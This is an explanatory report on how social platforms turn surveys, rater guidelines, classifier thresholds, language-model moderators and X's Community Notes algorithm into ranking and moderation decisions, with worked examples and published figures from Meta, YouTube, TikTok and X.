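A term for predicted survey answers has less effect on ranking when the model behind it is weak. With X's August weights, the attack on the mayor scored 0.080 and the flood photograph scored 0.046. Suppose X added a term for the predicted chance that a reader calls a post worth their time. If the model predicts 60 percent for the photograph and 30 percent for the attack, a weight of about 0.11 would put the photograph first. A model that can barely tell the two apart might predict 47 and 43 percent, and the weight would then have to be about 0.85.

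Three companies have published results from live tests or launches:

| Platform | Effect on survey answers | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou (two settings) | "Satisfied" up 0.9% and 0.5% | Watch time up 0.6% and 0.5% |
| TikTok | "Inappropriate" down 2.1% | Reports down 1.8%, dislikes down 2.6% |
| Facebook Reels | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Total engagement up 5.2% |

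The improvement in survey answers is unsurprising, since the companies had trained models to improve them. TikTok's drop in reports is better evidence, because people file reports without being asked. At Kuaishou and Facebook, engagement rose along with satisfaction, which suggests that the two often go together. But companies tend to write up the changes they launch, and they would have been less likely to launch a model that pleased people but cut their viewing time.

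The gains also seem limited to what the survey question asks about. Participants at the workshop agreed that most ranking changes don't measurably change people's satisfaction with a platform as a whole, let alone their general well-being.

### YouTube's surveys and evaluators

YouTube sends "millions of surveys per month", according to a product manager quoted by vidIQ, a company that sells tools to video makers. Viewers give a video a star rating and are then asked why they liked or disliked it. Arab News reported that YouTube used predicted answers to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently, a higher standard than avoiding regret. In 2026, YouTube's help pages still list satisfaction surveys among the main signals.

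YouTube (2019) announced in January that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules without doing so. Evaluators from across the United States would help it do this. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them through search or a subscription. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* explains that the evaluators come from outside the company and follow the same public guidelines that Google uses for search results. They are separate from the moderators who remove videos.

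Evaluators also judge how authoritative a video is. They consider whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise its subject requires, how reputable the speaker and channel are, and whether it is satire. Doctors and other certified experts help with subjects such as health. On topics like news, the platform gives more promotion to videos with higher scores.

The best-known result, from YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019), is an average drop of 70 percent in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos and harmful misinformation recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The drop followed more than 30 changes that year. YouTube compared four weeks in September and October with the time when it first acted on each type of video. The figure leaves out views that came through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. If YouTube used the same classifiers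 to demote videos and to count them, it would also leave out videos that the classifiers missed, which would still be recommended.

By 2021, YouTube said that viewing of borderline content from its recommendations was "significantly below 1%" and had set a goal of under 0.5 percent of all views. In 2026, its published description of the system still includes both evaluators and the promotion of authoritative videos.

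Cunningham and colleagues note that when YouTube demoted low-quality, tabloid-style videos in an earlier campaign, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group, so a two-week launch test would have shown only the drop.

### Facebook's surveys

Facebook used surveys to check its ranker well before it used them to train a ranker. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes showing people two stories and asking which they would rather see. If they picked the story the ranker had placed lower, engineers knew where to look for a problem.

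In May 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) announced that Facebook would use answers to the survey question "Is this post worth your time?" to predict which links people would find worthwhile and rank those higher. Facebook added photos and videos in August. From July 2020, it also used surveys, along with hidden and reported posts, to predict what people would rather not see. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) described further tests that asked which posts people found inspiring and which topics they wanted less of.

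A test from 2020 gives some idea of the effect. For 15 days Facebook included predicted "worth your time" answers when it ranked political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The survey hadn't asked whether anything was true. Perhaps people think less of false political posts once someone makes them stop and consider, or perhaps they dislike the sensational style that such posts tend to share. (Facebook also built a model of which posts people would call bad for the world, but limited its use after finding that the stronger version made people open the app less often.)

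The final ranking formula for Reels is confirmed to include survey predictions, but it is less clear how much the main feed relies on them today. Meta's page on ranking lists the "worth your time" prediction among more than 100 models, apparently in the second of three groups ordered by how well they indicate value. Meta's description of the feed, updated in June 2026, names no survey predictions, though it lists only some of the significant predictions the feed uses.

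#### The 2018 survey of trust in news

In January 2018 Facebook set out to rank news publishers partly by how much people trusted them. Its survey asked only two questions, reproduced in Gizmodo's *How Much Do You Trust Facebook*: whether people recognised certain websites, and how much they trusted each, from "entirely" to "not at all".

Critics expected partisans to manipulate the survey. According to Firstpost's *In a series of tweets, Facebook comes in defence of its two-question*, Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, replied that Facebook drew a new random sample every day and corrected it to represent the population, and that nobody could volunteer to rate a publisher. Steven Smith, a political scientist interviewed by Poynter, thought it was reasonable to ask a very large sample a few short questions.

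Even with a good sample, Facebook has to decide how to count people who have never heard of a site. If it counts only those who recognise the site, an obscure one with a thousand devoted readers can score higher than a national newspaper that half the country dislikes. If it counts everyone, a good local paper scores badly because few people know it. Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018) covered a study that found such ratings could be effective against misinformation, though not in the form Facebook had planned.

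In posts collected in Nieman Lab's *Do you recognize the following websites* (2018), Mosseri said that trust was a big signal for publishers Facebook had data on and was not used for the others. Facebook told Engadget (2018) that it would not release individual scores because they gave an incomplete picture of how a story ranked. Publishers therefore could not check scores that could affect their audience. Meta's 2026 list of predictions does not include trust in a publisher.

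### Who does the judging

Different kinds of people supply the judgments. Ordinary users answer surveys, YouTube pays outside evaluators, volunteers rate the notes in X's Community Notes, and editors at the Swedish public broadcaster score each story for importance and public service value.

The backgrounds of raters and survey respondents can affect the labels. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* warns that the way a company selects its raters can bias their ratings, and that demographic groups tend to answer survey questions differently. TikTok's data also suggest that background matters. When Yu and colleagues blanked out the inputs to their survey model one at a time, the user's language, region and device mattered most. However, people in different regions also see different videos, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of background. Showing the same posts to each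 group would be a cleaner test.

The selection of raters can change how a post is labeled. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of another would call a joke harmful. If the first group makes up 80 percent of the raters, 52 percent of raters will say "harmful" and the joke gets that label. If it makes up 20 percent, only 28 percent will say so. The instructions, the joke and everyone's opinions are the same in both cases, and hiring more raters in the same proportions wouldn't change either result.

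#### Language models as raters

Language models are an obvious substitute for human raters. Participants in the 2024 workshop expected them to judge quality faster and more cheaply, but had not settled how involved people should stay in decisions about individual posts. X has since started using Grok to label posts as bait.

A team can test a substitute by giving it posts that people have already rated and checking whether it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because a model that always answered "not harmful" would match rater A in the table above on 80 of 100 posts, the same number as rater B, but its kappa would be zero. A model that reached rater B's kappa of 0.375 would show only that it can replace one of two people who often disagree.

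Using language models as raters may also hide disagreement. When nine people split five to four, the team learns that a post is contested. If one model gives the same answer nine times, the team learns only that the model is consistent, because nine answers from the same training aren't nine separate opinions.

### Whose views the instructions carry

Raters judge what counts as good using instructions written by a company. The evaluators who assessed borderline content for YouTube worked from more than 160 pages of guidelines by Google, and YouTube chose to use those guidelines and to demote videos based on the results. When Gizmodo asked how YouTube defines borderline content, a spokesperson understated the company's role, saying "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies" and pointing to the evaluators.

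*YouTube Made 30 Changes to Lower ‘Borderline’ Video Views by 70 Percent*, published by NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media, objected to an instruction that raters give a low rating if a creator has "a mildly negative reputation" and to a statement that hate may also appear in "polite or even academic-sounding language". The first objection has some merit, because a reputation depends on whose opinions the rater looks up, and a creator could lose reach just because established newspapers dislike them.

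But NewsBusters could make the complaint only because Google publishes the guidelines. Anyone can read the passage about reputation, argue that it is unfair and propose a different one. A model trained on clicks may have learned an equally questionable preference, but critics would have no text to quote. When a platform uses a language model, the prompt serves the same purpose as the guidelines. A company could publish it, but X left such prompts out of its August release.

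Published guidelines still don't show how raters applied them to particular videos, how YouTube combines the answers into a score, or how high that score must be before YouTube demotes a video.

A company can also build its aims into a survey question, less visibly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. They cite former Facebook employees who said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Users who saw that question could not tell from its wording how Facebook wanted to use their answers.

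## How moderation rules become automated decisions

Moderation software also learns from people's judgments, but its mistakes can be more serious than ranking a post a few places too low in a feed. A classifier can get someone suspended by scoring their joke too high, or leave a threat visible to its target by scoring it too low.

### From a sentence of policy to a score

Suppose a platform forbids threats of violence, and three people reply to the post that blames the mayor for the flood. One writes "Someone should throw him in the river", another "I know where he parks", and the third "He'll drown in November", when the mayor is up for re-election. The public rule doesn't settle any of these cases, so the platform's guidance for reviewers has to specify whether a wish or a veiled hint counts as a threat, with examples of replies that do and don't count.

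Reviewers apply this guidance to thousands of posts, and each decision becomes a label. Engineers train a classifier on most of the labels and hold back the rest to test it. A conventional classifier learns whatever features of a post best predict the label, without ever receiving the rule. If most training posts containing "drown" were threats, it may give the election joke a high score even though the guidance allows it.

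Because a classifier learns from labeled examples, changing the written rule doesn't automatically change what it flags. If a company narrows a rule so that 2,000 of its 10,000 training examples of violations become acceptable, the classifier will keep flagging similar posts until people relabel those examples and engineers retrain the model. If the company trains its reviewers to be stricter, the next classifier trained on their labels will flag more posts, even though the public rule hasn't changed.

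### What a threshold trades away

Two measures describe what happens at a given threshold:

recall = violating posts acted on ÷ all violating posts

precision = violating posts acted on ÷ all posts acted on

Take a million posts, of which 1 percent break a rule, and two possible thresholds for the same classifier:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| Share of innocent posts flagged | 2% | 0.1% |
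| Violating posts acted on | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Innocent posts acted on | 19,800 | 990 |
| **Precision** | **31%** | **83%** |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, false alarms outnumber correct actions by more than two to one, because there are 99 innocent posts for every violating one. The share of false alarms grows as violations become rarer. If only 0.1 percent of posts broke the rule, even the higher threshold would catch 500 violating posts and 999 innocent ones.

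Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one prevents 18,810 wrongful removals but leaves up 4,000 more violating posts, a ratio of about 4.7 to 1. The lower threshold is therefore the better choice only for someone who thinks a missed threat is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single post. Let p be the probability that it breaks the rule, h the harm of leaving up a violating post and c the harm of acting on an innocent one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when

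p × h > (1 − p) × c

which means that the threshold should be

c ÷ (c + h)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 0.8. If a missed violation is fifty times as bad, as many people would say of child abuse images, it is about 0.02. (This assumes accurate probabilities, so that about 80 percent of posts with a score of 0.8 really do break the rule.)

The formula also gives different actions different thresholds on the same score. Demotion or a warning screen usually does less damage to an innocent author than removal, so c is smaller and the platform can act at a lower score. It might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95 and demote those between 0.7 and 0.95 while they wait for a reviewer.

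Hiring reviewers eases the trade-off. If people checked all 28,800 posts flagged at the lower threshold, the platform could keep most of the 90 percent recall and spare most of the innocent posts. One reviewer checking 400 posts a day would need 72 working days. But users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). At the invented rates above, checking the flagged posts from every hundred billion would take about 120,000 full-time reviewers.

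### Appeals and the next round of training

When an author appeals and a reviewer restores the post, the platform gains a corrected label for training. The platform can also find mistakes and restore posts without an appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts both kinds of restored posts.

Appeals reveal only some of a classifier's errors. Authors whose posts were silently demoted rarely appeal, and appeals can't reveal violations the classifier missed. User reports can, but members of a private group who don't object to slurs are unlikely to report one another. A classifier retrained on appeals and reports alone may therefore improve only on the kinds of cases people complain about.

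The remedy is for reviewers to label a random sample that includes posts with low scores. This is expensive because, if 1 percent of posts violate the rules, a sample of 10,000 contains only about 100 violations. Platforms need such samples anyway to estimate prevalence, the share of views that went to violating posts.

### Meta raises the bar for automated action

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) announced on 7 January 2025 that Meta would get "back to our roots around free expression". The company replaced its US fact-checkers with notes written by users, and it also changed its rules and how it enforced them.

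Meta narrowed its rules on hateful conduct, arguing that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Its automated filters had scanned for violations of any policy, but would now focus on illegal and high-severity ones, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a report. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing a post. FIRE, an American free-speech group, noted that Meta was also raising the threshold for demoting posts, and that several human reviewers would have to agree before a post was removed for a lesser violation.

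In the table above, requiring higher confidence moves a type of violation from the left column to the right. Ending automated searches for it reduces the classifier's recall to zero, leaving only what users report. A narrower rule changes which posts count as violations. Meta made all three changes at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change produced which result.

FIRE welcomed Meta's announcement because it believes automated flagging will always produce false positives. EFF, a digital rights group, also supported less automated flagging and more staff for appeals, but it condemned the new hateful-conduct rules as selective because they allowed more speech against LGBTQ+ people in particular. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97 percent of key areas, including hate speech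 and incitement to violence. A complete halt was unlikely, because Meta had said it would still act on reports.

### What happened to mistakes and to violations

Meta's removals for hateful conduct on Facebook fell to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that the figure was 7.4 million a year earlier, and that actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million over the same period.

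Mistakes fell as well. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the drop in the United States at half, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) at more than 75 percent since the effort began. Later in the year Meta began to publish precision for the whole world:

| Period | Precision on Facebook | Precision on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
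| End of June 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, but did not give the bug's duration.

Meta presented the falling number of mistakes as progress. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, objected that Meta was making fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. The million-post example supports this objection, since raising the threshold there cuts wrongful actions by 95 percent, from 19,800 to 990, with the same classifier. So Meta's figures don't show that its technology improved, though they do suggest that far fewer people lost posts they should have kept, which was one of the stated aims.

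How large the remaining error looks also depends on the denominator. Meta said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything users produced in the third quarter of 2025. The higher threshold in the example would also fall below 0.1 percent, with 990 errors in a million posts, although one in six of its actions is wrong. The raw count may matter more to the people affected. Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, according to Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*.

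Precision leaves out the violations that Meta missed, and so does the proactive rate, another figure that platforms like to quote. Facebook reported that its AI had found 95 percent of the hate speech it took down in the second quarter of 2020, up from 24 percent in its earliest reports (AdExchanger, *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*). If a platform removes 100 of 10,000 hateful posts and software finds 95 of those 100, the proactive rate is 95 percent, but recall is 1 percent.

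#### Reading the prevalence figures

Prevalence is the best available indication of whether Meta missed more violations, since people should have seen more of them if it had begun to miss many more. Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas through 2025 and the first half of 2026. Engadget highlighted early rises in violent content and harassment on Facebook. Violent and graphic content there later fell from roughly 0.19 percent of views to 0.15 percent after Meta adjusted its detection software, then rose to 0.20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes that last increase to world events.

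Prevalence figures are small percentages of an enormous number of views, and they depend on who labels the sample. When prevalence rose for nudity, violent content and bullying in the third quarter of 2025, Meta said the main cause was that better training and new procedures had changed how reviewers labelled the sample. If so, a change in labelling could also cause a fall. In March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to help measure prevalence. The next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from about 0.10 percent of views to 0.07, and in it Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Having people and the new tools label the same sample would show how much of the drop came from the change in measurement.

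Meta's prevalence figure for hateful conduct counts only what the current rules forbid. In June 2026 a Meta spokesman said that prevalence "did not increase throughout 2025", as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported. But posts that Meta began to allow in January 2025 dropped out of the count, so the figure could stay flat while users saw more of what the old rules had prohibited. Meta could check for this by labelling one sample under both sets of rules.

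The spokesman was answering a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that threats against US lawmakers and comments inciting violence against President Donald Trump both rose sharply after the changes. The spokesman and the study could both be right, because comments aimed at politicians make up a tiny part of what people view on Facebook, and even a large increase would barely change a site-wide average. One weakness of the study is that a before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that made politics angrier in the meantime.

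Social Media Today pointed out that Meta also took less action against dangerous organisations in the second quarter of 2025, even though it had promised to keep looking for terrorism. The drop could mean weaker detection or fewer such posts, because removal counts depend on both. When Instagram's hate speech removals jumped from 808,000 to 3.3 million in one quarter of 2020, Facebook's head of integrity attributed most of the rise to better detection.

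### The Oversight Board and the cross-check list

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions independently. In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily and for not disclosing whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. It called on Meta to identify and address harms from the new rules, including harms to LGBTQ+ people. In the same set of decisions, a majority of the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos about transgender people, but the Board overruled its decision to leave up three posts from the 2024 riots in Britain.

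The Board can overturn a decision about a particular post, but its wider recommendations don't bind Meta. Meta says it had answered 326 of them by the end of 2025 and has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent, though exploring feasibility doesn't commit it to making a change. Under one recommendation that Meta did adopt, users now get more specific notices when it removes their posts after a formal government report, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. This should make it easier for them to decide whether to appeal.

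The Board had earlier examined cross-check, a programme that gives posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before Meta acts on them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the programme covered 5.8 million users in 2020 and had exempted some of them from enforcement altogether. For the others, a post flagged by a classifier could stay up until staff reviewed it.

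Meta defended the programme as a way to avoid mistakes. When an author has millions of followers, a wrongful removal affects more people, which raises c in the threshold formula, but a real violation also reaches more people, which raises h. This weakens the case for a gentler process. The Board found in 2022 that these reviews took more than five days on average, by which time most people who would ever see a post have seen it. It concluded that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than the company's stated commitment to human rights. Meta accepted most of the Board's recommendations at least in part.

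### X's visibility labels

X's *Singapore Online Safety Report 2024* (2024) presents limiting a post's reach as more proportionate than simply removing the post or leaving it up. The code that X released in August 2026 shows how the company does this. Classifiers, language models and staff attach labels to posts and accounts, and a separate visibility filter uses the labels to determine who can see each post.

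Antipov lists labels for spam, malicious links, sexual content, graphic violence, abuse, incitement to hatred, violent speech, impersonation and hacked accounts, among others. Their effects differ:

| Label | Effect |
|---|---|
| Spam, from a classifier tuned for high recall | Followers can see the post, but X doesn't recommend it to strangers |
| Some kinds of sexual content | The same |
| Civic integrity | X may show the post only on the author's own page |
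| "For emergency use only" | X puts the post behind a warning and keeps it out of home feeds |

If the spam classifier wrongly flagged the photograph of the flooded street, the photographer would notice only that the post had stopped reaching new people. JOPR explains the difference by how much harm a false positive does. Hiding a post from followers withholds something they asked for, whereas strangers lose one recommendation among thousands. In the threshold formula, c is small for strangers, so X can act on much weaker evidence. The harm to the author may still be large, because someone with few followers depends on strangers for an audience.

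The filter applies its rules in order and stops at the first one that drops the post. Dropping a post can remove the replies beneath it, including replies that break no rules. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, an independent reading of the code, found that a label can have an expiry date, belong to an experiment, or apply only in certain countries or to certain viewers. Two people who follow the same author may therefore get different results.

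A label doesn't always mean that the author broke a rule. When Twitter published part of an earlier filter in 2023, it listed protecting revenue among the filter's purposes, along with legal compliance and users' trust. X still says that it may limit posts it considers low quality. *What's missing* points out that the code has the dummy value 9.99 in place of several severity cutoffs. Outsiders can therefore see what a label does but often can't see how sure X must be before applying it. That threshold sets the balance between missed violations and wrongful restrictions.

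#### Demotion without a label

X has a separate system for replies in busy conversations. A version of Grok scores each reply from 0 to 3. A reply that scores zero goes to the bottom of the ranking and normally also gets a label for risky replies. The code skips the label if the author is a government account or has a high internal reputation score, but Onyx Digital Intelligence found that the zero score still sends the reply to the bottom.

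Some authors on X can lose reach without a label to record it. *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes X's "Under the Hood" reports, which show users their labels and, since September, any limits that follow from local law. A demotion without a label would probably not appear in these reports. People outside X don't know how often such demotions happen.

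The system for coordinated spam has a different exemption. It doesn't check replies under posts by people with fewer than 1,000 followers, and the reason given in the code is "low blast radius". This saves computing power for the conversations that most people see. It also gives someone with 900 followers less protection from spam than someone with 1,100, a difference that isn't mentioned in any published rule.

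### Language models that read the policy

A language model can take the policy itself as input. The platform gives it the written rule, the reply about throwing the mayor in the river and perhaps the rest of the conversation, and asks whether the reply breaks the rule. When the rule changes, staff edit the text instead of relabelling thousands of examples. OpenAI offers an open model for this purpose, and its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests that policy writers also use the model to test what a draft rule allows and prohibits.

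This removes a slow step, but the policy's wording now directly affects every decision. If the policy says "calls for harm", the model may allow a post that only wishes for harm, and if it says "expresses a desire for harm", the model may flag many jokes about politicians. The platform still needs posts labelled by people to find out how the model applies the wording. It often needs a threshold as well. FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, describes a small moderation model that answers yes or no for each post and gives a confidence score, and the customer chooses the cutoff.

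X combines language models with fixed rules. To detect coordinated spam, a model reads a conversation and lists suspicious replies, which ordinary code then checks. The code discards the result if the newest reply isn't on the list, if the person who started the conversation has already answered that reply's author, or if the list contains only one post. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* endorses letting simpler code make the final decision. These checks should raise precision but lower recall, since a lone spam reply will always get past them.

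X's engineers wrote in a code comment that they withhold the model's instructions because publishing them would make the system easier to game. When the system stores a model's reasoning with a score, it keeps only the last 500 characters, so a reviewer who later opens the record may see only the end of the reasoning.

Meta plans to replace much of its existing moderation system with language models over the next few years. In December 2025 it said that new models had outperformed both its current software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. It intends to have people review less of the work that is easy to automate and give more attention to sensitive cases. By March 2026 it had begun to deploy the models.

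In August 2025, TikTok told staff in Britain that it planned to cut hundreds of moderation jobs as it, too, relied more on AI. It said automated systems already made more than 85 percent of its removals. Like Facebook's proactive rate, that percentage measures how much of the work software does, not how often it is right.

There is little published evidence on accuracy. Meta gave no error rates for its celebrity impersonation test, and impersonation is a fairly easy case because a checker can compare an account with the real one. A checker deciding whether a reply is a threat or a joke has no such reference. Instagram's precision rose from about 87 to 92 percent around the time of the first deployments, but Meta hasn't said how much of the rise came from the new models. X could probably publish more than it does, since its code already counts detections, malformed answers and skipped labels.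 The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but it doesn't require them to publish the prompts.

Appeals will be harder to keep independent as language models take over more reviewing. If the model that removed the joke about the mayor also reviews the appeal, using the same policy text, it will probably make the same mistake again. A human reviewer, or at least a different model, would give the author a better chance of getting the mistake corrected, and the platform a label that its own system hadn't produced.

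## How Community Notes finds agreement across political divides

Through Community Notes, X leaves much of the decision about misleading posts to users, whereas a company that moderates with classifiers and language models decides for itself which posts break its rules. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this aim of finding agreement across divides "bridging". X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can trace how the company's stated value is turned into the score that determines whether a note appears.

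### The model

Suppose the post blaming the mayor for the flood claims that he opened the floodgates too late, and a volunteer proposes a note. A simple vote on the note would favour whichever side had more volunteers. X instead fits a model that tries to predict every rating, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

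The overall mean, μ, is the general level of ratings. The rater intercept, i_u, measures how generous a rater is, so it is high for someone who calls nearly everything helpful. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, are positions on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X treats it as the note's helpfulness.

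The model calculates a factor for each rater from their ratings of notes, without data on who is on the left or the right. If two people repeatedly agree about notes and a third repeatedly disagrees with them, the model's predictions improve when the first two have factors with the same sign and the third has a factor with the opposite sign. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X, left-leaning raters tend to have negative factors and right-leaning raters positive ones.

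The fitting procedure looks for the values that minimise

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squared intercepts and mean) + 0.03 × (squared factors)

The last two terms are penalties that pull the values toward zero, and the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the other. So when shared viewpoint and general helpfulness could both explain a note's approval, the model attributes most of it to viewpoint.

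*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current rule for X's main scorer. A note qualifies if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. X refits the model every hour, and a note can start or stop qualifying until two weeks after it was written. Since late 2025, a second model has also been able to approve notes with fewer ratings.

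### Two notes with 90 percent approval

Two volunteers propose notes on the post about the floodgates. One note links to the water authority's log, which shows when the gates opened. The other says the mayor's critics voted against flood defences. Each note gets 36 "helpful" ratings and 4 "not helpful" ratings, but both camps rate the first note and only the mayor's supporters rate the second.

For simplicity, assume all raters are equally generous, with μ + i_u = 0.3, and the model has already placed the mayor's supporters at +1 and his critics at −1. The average rating is 0.9, so the note's intercept and factor must account for the remaining 0.6. Laprevotte calculates that the intercept penalty has the same effect as 8.97 extra ratings of zero helpfulness. The factor penalty is a fifth as large.

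For the note with the log, 18 of 20 raters on each side approve, so viewpoint explains nothing and the factor is 0:

i_n = (40 × 0.6) ÷ (40 + 8.97) = 0.49

For the note about the critics, every rater is at +1, so the ratings can't separate helpfulness from viewpoint. The penalties decide, and they make the factor five times as large as the intercept:

i_n = (40 × 0.6) ÷ (6 × 40 + 8.97) = 0.10

The table adds two variations on the second note:

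| Who rated the note | "Helpful" ratings | Intercept | Factor | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 supporters, 20 critics | 36 of 40 | 0.49 | 0 | Yes |
| 40 supporters | 36 of 40 | 0.10 | 0.48 | No |
| 80 supporters | 72 of 80 | 0.10 | 0.49 | No |
| 40 supporters, 5 critics | 41 of 45 | 0.44 | 0.11 | Yes |

Doubling the number of supporters makes almost no difference, whereas five approving critics lift the note over the line. (X's further checks might still hold it back.)

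Because of the intercept penalty, a note's result also depends on how many people rate it. If ten people from both sides all approved the note with the log, its intercept would be 0.37, and it would have to wait for more ratings. Twelve approvals would be just enough to reach the 0.40 threshold. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and had passed every check except that threshold. About a third had good enough ratings on average but too few of them. Many will never get more, because raters tend to lose interest within days.

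As a side effect, a mildly favourable rating can count against a note. In the example, a "somewhat helpful" rating leaves only 0.2 to attribute to the note, which pulls down an intercept of about 0.40.

### What a note does to a post

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), by Isaac Slaughter and co-authors, examined 40,074 posts on X. For posts that received a note, the researchers estimated what would have happened without it by using synthetic controls, which are weighted blends of other posts whose engagement had followed the same course until the note appeared. Reposts after the note appeared were 45.7 percent lower than the estimate, but over a post's whole life the reduction was only 11.4 percent. This implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts happen before the note appears.

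X's earlier A/B test found a drop of 25 to 34 percent. Part of the gap may come from indirect effects that an A/B test misses, such as followers never seeing a post because someone decided not to repost it.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team, cites research in which notes roughly doubled the odds that people deleted their misleading posts. It also cites a finding that people trust notes more than generic misinformation flags because notes explain what is wrong. That is encouraging, though a reader can trust a note's author and still believe the post.

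The algorithm measures agreement, so the accuracy of notes has to be checked separately. Medical researchers who examined notes about Covid-19 vaccines judged 97 percent of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable case because volunteers can cite health agencies and published trials, whereas a claim about what a politician meant has no equivalent source.

### Few notes appear, and most appear late

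X showed 8.3 percent of the notes that volunteers proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours, according to research cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026). In another study cited there, the average delay was 65.7 hours. In Laprevotte's more recent data, X showed 10.7 percent of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256).

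A low share isn't bad in itself, because many proposed notes argue with an opinion or explain a joke. But the Board also cites a study of misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note, which found that users never saw the note in 74 percent of cases.

Laprevotte proposes to show a note sooner if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes X has already shown. The comparison covers eight measures, including support and opposition from each side and the number of strongly partisan raters. In a replay of X's data, X would have published 39.2 percent more notes by using this rule alongside the existing one. Notes that passed both rules typically passed the new one 0.9 hours sooner, a modest gain against delays of a day or more. People to whom X had shown notes at random rated the added notes helpful 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent for all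 the notes X published.

### Notes drafted by AI

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in July 2025 and admitted the first in September. AI writers can propose notes, but people still rate them. Late that year, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception.

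Indicator described the people behind the bots as hobbyists and researchers. In October, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta reported that X itself ran the six dominant bots. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes her own attempt to build one.

Miller and colleagues explain how X's AI note writer works. It collects posts that users have flagged and predicts which could get a published note. Two versions of Grok research the claim and draft notes, and several filters reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, this system wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones, and its notes received 22 percent of volunteers' ratings. The number of notes published per day, by people and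 AI together, rose 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026.

No human had proposed a note for 42 percent of the posts that had a published one. The team concludes that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But some of those posts may have had no volunteer willing to do the research, in which case they would have had no note without the AI.

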